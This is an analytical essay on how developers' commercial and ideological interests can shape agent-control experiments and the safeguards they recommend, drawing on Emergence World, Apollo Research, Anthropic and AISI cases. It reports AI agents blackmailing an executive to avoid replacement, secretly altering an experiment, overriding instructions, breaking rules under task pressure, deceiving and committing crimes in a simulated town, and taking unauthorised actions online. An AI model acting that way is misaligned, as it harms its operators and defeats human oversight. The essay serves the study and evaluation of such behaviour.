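# Conflict of interest when the developer of an agent-control experiment recommends its own solution

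## What the conflict of interest is and how it can affect a study

In research on AI safety, a conflict of interest can arise when an organisation tests whether AI systems keep to their rules and then recommends a remedy that it also sells, builds or campaigns for. Usually, a company reports that the systems in its experiment broke their rules and recommends a kind of safeguard that it offers. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* (2026), for instance, ends with a call for "formally verified safety architectures", and the company's product page, *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, offers "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". The people who design such an experiment have something to gain from its result. This does not show that the experiment is wrong, but readers need to know which design choices could have affected the result.

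### Agents, runtime gates and formal verification

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little or no human input at each one. It is usually built around a language model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools that developers connect to the model. An agent can make a payment or delete files itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless a person follows it.

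An agent-control experiment tests whether agents stay within the limits that people set for them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is one such experiment, run at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company Naver. In each of its 97 workplace scenarios, an agent cannot finish its job without breaking a rule. In one, a payment needs two signatures and one is missing. The people who could approve the payment are away and the agent cannot ask them, so it can obey the rule only by leaving the job unfinished and reporting back. Code then checks whether the agent changed the item that the rule protects. Lee and colleagues tested twelve models in 13,968 runs.

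One of two safeguards that come up often in reports on such experiments is the runtime gate, software that blocks an agent's action unless stated conditions hold, whatever the agent decides. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built four of them for a simulated airline desk. The airline's booking tool would cancel any reservation on request, even one protected by the airline's policy, because the policy existed only as text that the agent was supposed to follow. Before the tool runs, their cancellation gate reads the proposed action and the booking record, checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, then allows or rejects the call. It contains no language model, so the same request on the same record always gets the same answer. With the four gates in place, the share of tasks that a small OpenAI model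 completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which samples some cases, a proof covers every case that the specification describes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a proof to each action, which a small program checks before the action runs. In the paper's example, an agent arranges a family's trip on a budget of €2,000, and a hotel booking goes through only if the agent proves that total spending, fees included, stays within the limit. This holds even if somebody has hijacked the agent. However, it does not protect against a badly written contract. If the family forgets to say where the hotel should be, the agent can supply a valid proof and still book one in the wrong town. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*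 (2025), a research agenda, includes this limit when it describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

### Conflict, bias, misconduct and belief

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it as conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. An Institute of Medicine committee adapted this definition in 2009 in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of such influence. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role, which in an agent-control experiment is to give an accurate account of how agents behave. Secondary interests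 include sales, career advancement, recognition and the satisfaction of having been right, and most of them are legitimate. The committee explains that policies focus on money because it is easier to measure, and says that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests.

Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. The committee defines it this way because a study involves many small decisions, and outsiders who reviewed them all would still seldom learn the motives behind them. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that law and public policy already had a clear definition and should keep it. But the legal concept developed for people who owe loyalty to a client or beneficiary. A company that publishes an experiment on its website owes its readers no such duty, so the medical definition seems more useful in that case.

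A company that sells runtime gates and tests agents without them has a conflict of interest from the day it plans the test, even if every number it later reports is correct. Bias is a systematic error in the result. If an analyst counts every log entry that could be either a violation or a harmless slip as a violation, the violation rate is biased, whether or not the analyst's employer sells gates. An analyst who deletes the runs in which the agents obeyed commits misconduct, which the National Academies treat as a different kind of offence with its own procedures.

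Honest prior belief is harder to classify. A professor who has argued for twenty years that only proofs can make software safe, and who owns no shares, may read the doubtful log entries the same way the company's analyst does. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that ideology as well as industry can capture independent evaluation, and they list how to mitigate ideological conflicts among the questions for further research. Belief can also come before the financial interest. The people who found companies to sell proofs are those who already think agents need them, so a match between a firm's product and its recommendation does not show which led to the other.

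Of all these, unintentional bias may do the most damage. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* says it can threaten research more than deliberate misconduct does, because the people affected do not know that their behaviour has changed.

### Five claims in one recommendation

A report that moves from "agents broke the rules" to "adopt this safeguard" contains at least five separate claims. With X for the violation and R for the remedy, they are:

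1. The agents did X in the experiment.
2. Agents would do X in real use.
3. Existing safeguards cannot stop X.
4. R would stop X.
5. R is better than its rivals.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Even excellent evidence that the agents did X is not evidence that R is better than the alternatives. Doubts also accumulate, so a reader who is 80% confident of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident of all five.

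A secondary interest can influence a study at any of these points through ordinary design choices, without anyone lying. The National Academies observe that a lead investigator has discretion over countless decisions, many of them hidden, and that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. Agent-control experiments have few standard methods yet.

Even a plain statement of what agents did depends on the measure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests agents in simulated economies and counts several kinds of violation separately. One model, GLM-5, had a violation rate of 2.7% for numerical and similar rules, 0% for discrimination and 41.7% for privacy. A developer could truthfully put any of these figures in a headline. The name given to a behaviour also matters. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses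 the term "deliberative misalignment" for cases in which a model broke a constraint under pressure to meet a target and later judged its own conduct unethical. The experimenters observed an inconsistency between an action and a later judgment, but the term makes the much stronger suggestion that the agent weighed the matter and chose to do wrong.

Whether agents would break a rule in real use depends largely on the scenario. When Lee and colleagues instructed their agents to keep going until the task was complete, the agents broke a rule in 43.6% of runs when the rule was in an internal document and 8.5% when the user stated it in the request. Each figure comes from a setup that resembles some workplaces, but in many workplaces an agent could also ask somebody, which the experiment rules out. Lee and colleagues report both figures. A seller of safeguards who had run only the document version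 would have reported only the 43.6%, which is accurate but doesn't show that the rate can be much lower.

The claim about existing safeguards is probably the easiest to leave untested, because an experimenter can study whether agents will break a written rule without switching on the permissions and checks that an ordinary business already has. Reddy and colleagues did test it. Besides the airline, they tried a simulated shop whose tools already block forbidden cancellations, and the gates added little there. If they had tested only the airline, the gates would have looked useful nearly everywhere.

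The claim that R would stop X depends heavily on words such as "verified", "guaranteed" and "cannot". Ciliberto and colleagues subtitle their paper *Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break*, then explain at length what the commitment depends on, including an accurate description of the tools and a working isolation layer. Marketing copy tends to repeat the subtitle without these conditions. A buyer who hears "proved safe" may then believe that a proof about a specification also covers what happens in the real world.

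A developer who compares its own solution with rivals chooses both the rivals and the criteria. Yang (2026) presents AgentTrust, a program that inspects agents' actions before they run, free under an open licence and available commercially on request. A table in the paper compares it with seven other systems on six features, and only AgentTrust has all six. Yang lists four of those features as the program's new contributions. Even if every entry in the table is correct, a rival developer could just as easily make its own system come out ahead by choosing the features.

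### Reassuring and alarming results

Unlike the developers in most of the examples so far, who profit from bad news, the companies that make the models usually benefit from good news. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that these companies face a "structural conflict of interest" because they compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. The conflict is structural because it comes from holding both roles, regardless of who the staff are. One result, they write, is internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, similarly write that companies scope their evaluations to confirm readiness for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible.

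Several people who signed *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and more auditing would bring those organisations more work. I think the argument still holds, because its main premise, that a developer earns money from a model once it is on sale, is easy to check. The evidence that this incentive distorts results is weaker. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review, examined Google DeepMind's own argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims against its developer. It found important gaps but attributed them to the state of the field rather than to anything specific to the company.

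The experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates how much two honest developers' results could differ. A model developer hoping for reassurance might state the rule in the request and leave out the instruction to persist, and would find violations in 4.7% of runs. Using the same models and rules, a seller of safeguards might hide the rule in a document and tell the agent to finish no matter what, and would find violations in 43.6%. The choice of model could widen the gap further, since in the second condition one model broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and another in 89.7%.

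A seller also benefits from alarming results when its report describes agents without the remedy, and from reassuring results when it describes agents with it. A reader should therefore check whether the report tests agents under harsh conditions without the remedy and gentle conditions with it. Model developers can also have mixed interests, since some of them sell safeguards alongside their models.

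### Why developers test and propose remedies at all

Interested parties need not keep out of this research, because model developers have access that others lack. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluation needs data, logs and access to the model, and that the companies hold most of this. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be credible but have too little access to judge the risk. This argument is weaker for an independent seller of safeguards, which often has no more access to a model than any other customer.

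A better reason to let developers test their own safeguard is that they know where it is likely to fail, and some of them check for those failures. Reddy and colleagues audited each of their gates and reported that one produced nearly all the improvement, while another was right only 5% of the time when it blocked something. The National Academies accept a similar argument in medicine. They say a hospital may let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it if the scientist's involvement is necessary for safe and correct use, though they expect such cases to be exceptional.

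Speed is another reason for developers to test their own systems. AI systems change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can test a new version and propose a repair on the day it exists, while an outside team may still be negotiating its contract. However, model developers cause some of that delay themselves. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted what outside evaluators may see and have demanded results at very short notice. Developers could therefore reduce the advantage that justifies testing their own systems by giving outside evaluators more access and time.

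## Finding out who gains from the finding and from the remedy

Most of the interests behind an agent-control experiment are public, though the report on it often omits them. The developer's product pages, funding announcements and job advertisements will usually show what it sells and who funds it.

### How to list the interests

A reader can start by listing the organisation's products, customers, investors and grant funders, the shares its staff own, and the policies it has publicly argued for. Job advertisements are also worth reading because they show what a company plans to sell next. Shareholdings are the hardest to find out, since a private company need not publish them. But start-up employees commonly own shares or options, so unless the report rules this out, a reader can reasonably assume that its authors will be better off if the company grows.

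Each entry needs a date, because a product that was already on sale when the team designed the experiment could have influenced the design. A product launched two years later probably did not, unless the plan for it already existed.

The reader can then ask what the organisation gains if people believe the finding and, separately, what it gains if they adopt the remedy. Suppose a university group finds that agents leak passwords and advises companies to buy monitors. The group gets a well-cited paper if people believe the finding, but gains nothing further if companies buy the monitors. A company that makes monitors would gain a little from the same finding and a great deal from the sales.

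Knowing who gains can help readers decide which claims to read most sceptically. An organisation that gains from the finding has a reason to overstate what the agents did, or how often they would do it in real use. If it gains from the remedy, it has a reason to play down existing safeguards and rival products.

The table applies both questions to six types of developer. It assumes an alarming finding, that agents broke their limits.

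| Type of developer | If people believe the finding | If people adopt the remedy | What to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Loses sales if its own model did badly; gains if rivals' models did worse | Gains if it sells the remedy, or if the remedy is a rule that costs rivals more | Launch dates, safeguards on sale, positions on pending laws |
| Seller of agent safeguards | Gains worried customers | Gains sales, especially if few others offer the same thing | Products, investors, date of each launch |
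| Paid evaluator | Gains demand for testing, but may lose the client it embarrassed | Gains contracts if the remedy is more outside testing | Client list, largest client, who controls publication |
| Grant-funded non-profit | Gains attention and a better case for its next grant | Gains influence, and perhaps a larger programme | Main funders, their stated views, renewal dates |
| Government institute | Gains standing and a case for a larger budget, but may annoy ministers who want AI investment | Gains staff or powers if the remedy is public oversight | Parent ministry and its other aims |
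| Academic group | Gains publications and citations | Gains users for its method, and income if it owns a patent or a company | Second affiliations, consulting, free access to models |

Many organisations belong in more than one row. Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, lists companies that he thinks make AI safer at a profit. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, writes standards for AI risk and insures against it. Another, Irregular, sells security products and tests models. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular ran the test in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, and that it was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When a test goes wrong, any evaluator in that position, however careful, has a further interest in people blaming the model rather than the way the test was set up.

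### Apollo Research, an evaluator with a monitor to sell

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while it pursues other goals. It began in 2023 as a grant-funded non-profit project and estimated then that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) still ended with an invitation to funders. So Apollo had something to gain from alarming findings well before it had a product. It also charges model developers for evaluations, though Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids payment that depends on the result.

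In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay its investors but also commits to a public purpose. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing faster than a non-profit could serve, that an adequate response to the risks needed a much larger organisation, and that AI safety was going to be a large market, which it intended to "build out and shape". The third reason matters most for interpreting its research, because a company that wants to build a market for AI safety needs customers who think that AI is unsafe. Ten investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, paid for a separate product team, which began with software for monitoring coding agents.

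Apollo also described several safeguards. It reserved the third board seat, and the sixth once the board grows to that size, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It said philanthropy would continue to fund its governance work and some of its research. An outside firm valued the intellectual property the company bought from the non-profit.

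Of these safeguards, the valuation protects the charity from selling its work too cheaply, but has no bearing on whether later research is biased. The mission seats could matter more, but one seat in three and two in six both come to a third of the votes, and the announcement mentions no veto. The rest of the board can therefore outvote a mission director's objection. The separation between research and product is probably stronger for findings about scheming than for findings about monitors. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team whose research and product halves "feed into each other", while the scheming researchers are in a different team.

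Apollo introduced the product, Watcher, in February. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) opens with the claim that agents were "too insecure and unreliable to run unsupervised at scale" and then offers Watcher as the solution. Apollo also tests other companies' monitors. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists a July 2026 campaign against auto mode, the system Anthropic uses to decide whether its coding agent's next action may go ahead. Watcher does the same job for the same agent. Anthropic took part in the campaign and presumably knew this, but a customer who reads the results should know it too, since a weakness in auto mode is a reason to buy Watcher.

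In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet, across 10 of 122 runs. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the decision to disclose the incident, but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. The magazine introduced him as the head of an organisation that studies scheming and did not mention that Apollo sells a monitor.

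Readers should have had that information, but the advice seems right regardless. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the same magazine, "You just don't test without monitoring." Watcher is mainly a product for companies that use coding agents, so Apollo stood to gain only indirectly from a remark about a government laboratory. The link became more direct when Apollo Research published *Announcing Watcher Live*, which gave the summer's incidents, including AISI's, as the reason that safety measures were now critically important. It also advertised a monitor that catches 93% of high-severity failures, a figure that comes from Apollo's own dataset. The incidents are good evidence that somebody should watch agents, but not that Watcher does it better than its competitors.

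Hobbhahn made similar recommendations to the US Senate on 30 September. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he asked for independent evaluation throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and efforts to keep models' reasoning readable by people. Apollo supplies the first two. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published the day before, Apollo Research argued that outside evaluators need the access of an employee and said it had been taking steps to become such an evaluator. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) stated in the opening summary of *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that Apollo had a pilot of this kind with OpenAI, so readers of that post learn about Apollo's interest alongside its argument.

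The finding behind the Senate testimony has support from outside Apollo. At the same hearing, Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, said that about 700 of OpenAI's agents helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. A senator who discounted everything Hobbhahn said would still have had good reason to worry about agents. The choice of remedy depends more on Hobbhahn's judgment, so his company's interest matters more there.

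Hobbhahn discusses the risk that Apollo is taking in the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post. He argues that selling safety products makes sense only if the market rewards the same things that reduce extreme risks. Otherwise, he says, such products are "an actively bad idea", because the company would drift towards whatever earns money. He thinks monitoring is the most promising case because many businesses want it and the methods should carry over to more capable systems, but he admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

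One reader objected that a "safety monitor" might mainly make agents reliable enough to sell, and so make it more profitable to build powerful models. The company agreed that good monitors could make commercial agents more effective, but judged the effect on the most advanced models to be small compared with the work of the hundreds of people who improve them full-time. That may well be true, but the company would have to drop the product if the answer were different, and neither side offered data.

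### Anthropic, whose finding hurt its product and helped its policy case

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its name for cases in which a model chooses to harm the organisation it works for to protect its goals or itself. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic and its competitors. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email for an invented company and is instructed to promote American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive with different aims is about to replace it, and that the same executive is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail would look like the only way for the model to protect its goal.

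In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers added to the prompt, and then 12% of the time. None of the models misbehaved in a control condition with no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

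Anthropic loses if businesses believe this finding, because it sells Claude as an agent and the study advised caution about giving current models sensitive information and little supervision. But the study also called for more safety research and for "transparency from frontier AI developers", both of which Anthropic's policy favours. A rule requiring every large developer to publish its safety tests would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that publishes little, because Anthropic already does much of the work. Anthropic may also gain a reputation for candour, which could help with customers worried by the finding.

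In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a hearing where Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, was a witness. Representative Neal Dunn asked about Claude's attempt at blackmail. Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce such risks, but this did little to reassure Dunn. Anthropic had supplied both the finding under discussion and a witness who could recommend a remedy.

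In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers, and that the California transparency law it had supported exempted smaller companies. The dispute was about Anthropic's political activity in general rather than this study. Sacks had interests of his own, as a venture investor serving in an administration that wanted fewer state laws on AI.

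The accusation is partly fair when applied to the study. Anthropic did remove the model's harmless options, and a headline of 96% reaches far more people than the explanation of how it arose. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such results are "easy to misread" because researchers deliberately stage the conditions. However, Anthropic described the staging in detail and released its code, so anyone who suspected it of rigging the scenario could change the emails and run it again. Amodei's reply is also incomplete, because sparing small companies answers the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups but doesn't rule out the possibility that it would gain on large rivals.

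The follow-up *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) changed several choices that an interested developer could have used to its advantage. Two of its authors are from Anthropic, and others are from AISI, the research programme MATS and a company called Theorem. In 2025 an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had sorted the transcripts into harmful and harmless. This time OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted them for the frequency estimates, and the authors published all the transcripts. They also warn readers not to rank the models, because they ran each model only 20 times and had tailored many details of the scenarios to the models they were working with. The outside authorship protects less than it appears to, because Lynch, the first author, did the work on an Anthropic fellowship.

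The follow-up also changed who stands to lose. Its first two case studies lead with competitors' models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In the first, an agent objects to an experiment its employer told it to run. Gemini secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, another company's model did so once, and the remaining ten models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues also report unflattering results for Claude, including that Claude Opus 4.6 openly overrode its instructions in 13 of 20 runs. Still, if a company were choosing between Claude and Gemini, this report would help Anthropic much more than the earlier one. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini, which makes deliberate targeting of a rival less likely but leaves the comparison with the other models uneven. A list of interests drawn up for the 2025 study would therefore be wrong for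 the 2026 one, even though the company and the subject are the same.

### Advocates of independent evaluation

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue for outside evaluation. Like some of the people who signed *Frontier AI Auditing*, they stand to gain from it. They write that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", for the same reason that firms do not audit their own accounts. They add that academic benchmarks measure too little and that regulators lack the expertise, and say their own method can fill the gap. All five authors work at Forum AI, the organisation behind the method, and two also have university posts.

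The method builds an automated judge from the assessments of human experts. Experts assess a set of AI answers and explain their reasoning, the team turns that reasoning into standards, and engineers adjust a language model until its verdicts match the experts'. The method was first tried on AI answers about the news rather than on agents. The judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on political neutrality, where 1 is a perfect match. It was also much better at judging the quality of the sources cited in the answers than general-purpose models without this preparation.

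Forum AI gains little from the finding that developers grade themselves too kindly, but it does gain from the remedy. This gives it a conflict of interest like the developers', because its team built the judge, chose what to compare it with and reported that it did better. Forum AI publishes its standards but keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. That is a sound reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the same test. If Forum AI later charged AI companies for assessments, it would also have a paid evaluator's fear of losing clients.

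The general case for outside evaluation does not depend on trusting Forum AI, but the claim that this method is the right kind of evaluation needs evidence from people who do not supply the method.

### Interests other than money

UK AISI, part of a government department, has nothing to sell, but its research can still serve its interests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) calls monitorability, the extent to which monitors can catch a misbehaving system, a priority for the institute's research. In May 2026 the institute warned that people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the institute that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. The December result supports the institute's forecast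 and its choice of priority. Reporting that the May warning was mistaken would have been awkward for the institute, though not disastrous.

A commitment to a research programme can have the same effect on a whole organisation. In its May 2026 update, Apollo made the "science of scheming" its main research agenda and asked whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default. It presented this as an open question, but said in the same passage that it expected future models to be much harder to align than current ones. If the answer were clearly no, several years of work would matter much less. Researchers in that position may keep looking after a negative result and stop after a positive one, even if they aren't thinking about money.

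Reputation attaches more to individuals. Apollo's first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), given at the same hearing as Hobbhahn's testimony, he says he left OpenAI partly because he was losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He also puts the chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Kokotajlo may be a good guard against investors who want Apollo to chase profits, since he gave up a job at a leading AI company over such concerns. But he is less likely to object if Apollo overstates a danger he has publicly warned about.

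Ideology affects sceptics as well. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Hobbhahn stressed that, in the same incidents, agents had repeatedly chosen routes nobody had authorised. The two accounts are compatible, and each fits its author's earlier interests. Mitchell is more worried about people misusing capable systems, while Hobbhahn runs an organisation that studies deceptive ones.

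Grants come closest to a financial interest. A non-profit that depends on one foundation knows roughly what that foundation worries about and when it will decide whether to renew the grant. Even if staff distort nothing, a foundation that worries about loss of control will tend to fund the groups that keep finding signs of it. A reader can look up the funder's published strategy and check whether the group has ever reported a result that would have disappointed the funder.

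Recording every opinion as an interest would disqualify the whole field, because everyone who knows enough to run an agent-control experiment has opinions about agents. A workable rule is to record a non-financial interest only when the result could force somebody to withdraw a public prediction, or could end a programme or a grant. Under that rule, the list would include AISI's May warning and, if the experiment is about automating research, Kokotajlo's 2028 estimate, but not a researcher's general unease about AI.

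## Separating what was tested from what is recommended

Emergence AI would gain if businesses came to believe that agents need formal verification, which is a reason to check whether its experiment supports that recommendation. The quickest check is whether some agents worked under formal verification while others, in otherwise identical conditions, did not, because an experiment cannot measure the effect of something that is the same in every run. The company's study, Emergence World, suits this check because the researchers published their prompts and logs as well as their results in May 2026.

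### Five copies of one town

Emergence AI built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a town hall and a police station. It placed ten agents in each of five copies of the town and left them to run for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools that let them walk around, send messages, write blog posts, search the internet and pay each other. They could also punch, steal and set buildings on fire.

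Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, the town's currency. Each agent began with three credits and could earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Agents could also change the town's constitution, create new agents or remove existing ones if 70% voted in favour. Every copy had the same ten roles, such as scientist, resource strategist and conflict mediator.

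The only planned difference between the five worlds was the language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in a separate world. In the fifth world, Claude and GPT-5-mini ran two agents each, and Gemini and Grok ran three each.

The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's blog post, and the deception counts come from the paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. A verified deception is a statement that the researchers confirmed was false by checking the world's records.

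| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0 |

This is good evidence that, with these prompts and tools, the choice of model matters a great deal. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap between 0 and 683 crimes, and the company says repeat runs of each world turned out much the same. However, it doesn't report the number of repeats or their crime totals, and the published figures come from one representative run per world.

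The results are weaker evidence about each model maker's products in general because the researchers chose cheaper variants to save money. Their appendix shows that the Grok agents ran on a "non-reasoning" version, which Euronews (2026) described only as Grok's latest model.

### What the company recommends and what it sells

In its blog post, Emergence AI moves from its results to its recommendation in a few sentences. It says that agents explore the limits of their environment and sometimes find ways round their guardrails. It adds that there appears to be no reliable way to constrain them fully with "purely neural approaches", such as training a model to behave well, and concludes that formally verified safety architectures "must become a foundational layer" of autonomous systems.

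Satya Nitta, the chief executive and one of the paper's six authors, called the company's version of this remedy "neuroformal" when Mishra interviewed him for the business technology site Verdict. A language model does the reasoning, inside a scaffold of formal methods that limits its actions "with mathematical certainty". Nitta said the company had pilots in the semiconductor industry, where it uses formal specifications to check chip design and manufacturing. He also said the company could lead the field in verified code generation.

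Emergence AI has a research lab in India devoted to the same idea. On its undated web page, *Building Verified Autonomous Systems for Mission-Critical AI*, the lab says it plans to put such systems into semiconductors and business data pipelines within five years, and warns that the window for safe autonomous AI is closing. The page lists the lab's papers, technical blog and open-source tools as "Coming Soon".

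The company therefore recommends a remedy very close to the one it sells and plans to sell. The paper names the authors' employer but does not mention this line of business. The representative runs lasted from late March to mid-April 2026, and because the page is undated, it cannot be used to establish whether the commercial plans came first. But the company already had pilots and a specialist lab when it discussed the results, so it had probably been working on both for some time.

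### Was the remedy varied?

Emergence World already had runtime gates that checked where an agent was. An agent could vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. It had to be close to another agent to punch or rob it, and at a building to burn it. The gates did not check whether an act was legal, so an agent standing next to its victim could still punch or rob it.

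Emergence World cannot show whether stricter gates would have reduced crime, because all five worlds had the same gates. It contains evidence that agents broke rules, but none that the recommended remedy would stop them or that it is better than the alternatives. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, ran their airline agent both with and without gates, so they could measure the difference the gates made.

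The researchers acknowledge much of this. In the paper, Emergence AI lists runtime gates, automated review and self-government by agents as possible forms of oversight, calls them "individually plausible and collectively untested over long horizons", and leaves the question for later work. The company also advertises in its blog post that users of the platform can vary constraints such as verification requirements in a controlled way. So it could have tested a stricter gate but chose to compare models first. That is a natural first use of a new platform, and a comparison of famous chatbots was bound to attract more readers than a comparison of permission checks.

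The second season did not compare one gate with another either, as far as published accounts show, though it added evidence about how agents misbehave. In a July interview, Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), Nitta said the main novelty was the addition of models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. He also described "black swan events", shocks that the agents could not foresee. In China, 杨's *AI模拟实验现失控行为* reported the results in September. Seven identical worlds each ran different models, and the shocks included phishing attacks and disinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted a false story without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

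The first season varied the model while keeping the same weak gates and written rules. The crime total was 683 with Gemini and 0 with Claude. A buyer with only these results would choose a different model before commissioning a proof. Fifteen days without a crime is no guarantee, and Claude's agents misbehaved in other ways, but the experiment offers more support for changing the model than for the blog post's solution.

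Formal verification also goes a step beyond a gate. An ordinary permission check, written and tested in the usual way, could refuse every request to burn a building. To justify formal verification, the company would need evidence that ordinary checks fail often enough for a proof to be worth the extra effort. None of the study's worlds included an ordinary check of this kind or a formally verified one.

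### What the impossibility theorems add

The paper's case for gates rests mainly on other researchers' mathematics. As Emergence AI summarises it, Wolf and colleagues proved that an adversary can bring out any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, using a prompt of limited length. Glukhov and colleagues argued that censoring outputs by their meaning is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Ball and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that reliably filtering prompts would take an impractical amount of computing.

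If these results apply to the models in use, they would show that neither training nor filtering alone can give a complete guarantee against a capable adversary. That matters to a bank whose agent reads emails from strangers. The researchers also conclude that no combination of training and filtering is sufficient. That may be true, but it needs further argument, since each theorem as they describe it concerns one method.

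The theorems would not establish how often an agent fails when nobody is attacking it. No adversary was searching for a prompt that would break the agents in Emergence World, so the 683 crimes are not examples of what Wolf and colleagues proved. The theorems also would not show that a measure without a guarantee is too weak to use. Businesses rely on many imperfect controls, and whether one is good enough depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does.

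The results do not show that gates succeed where filters fail. A gate avoids the difficulty filters have when its condition is easy to compute, such as whether a payment has two signatures. If it had to decide whether a message was honest, it would have the same difficulty.

The remedy may still be sound, because a gate holds even when a model ignores its instructions or is tricked. The results also give it some indirect support, because four models with the same written rules behaved so differently that a business should not rely on written rules alone. The proposal is also modest, since the researchers present gates as one of four layers, alongside training, oversight of the whole population of agents and outside monitoring, and say the platform should be used to study how badly specified gates fail. A reader can accept all of this without believing that Emergence World tested the remedy.

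### Which of the recorded acts a gate would stop

The agents committed every crime in the totals with one of three tools, for punching, stealing or burning. A stricter gate on those tools could have blocked all of these crimes, but so could deleting the tools, which would have required no proof.

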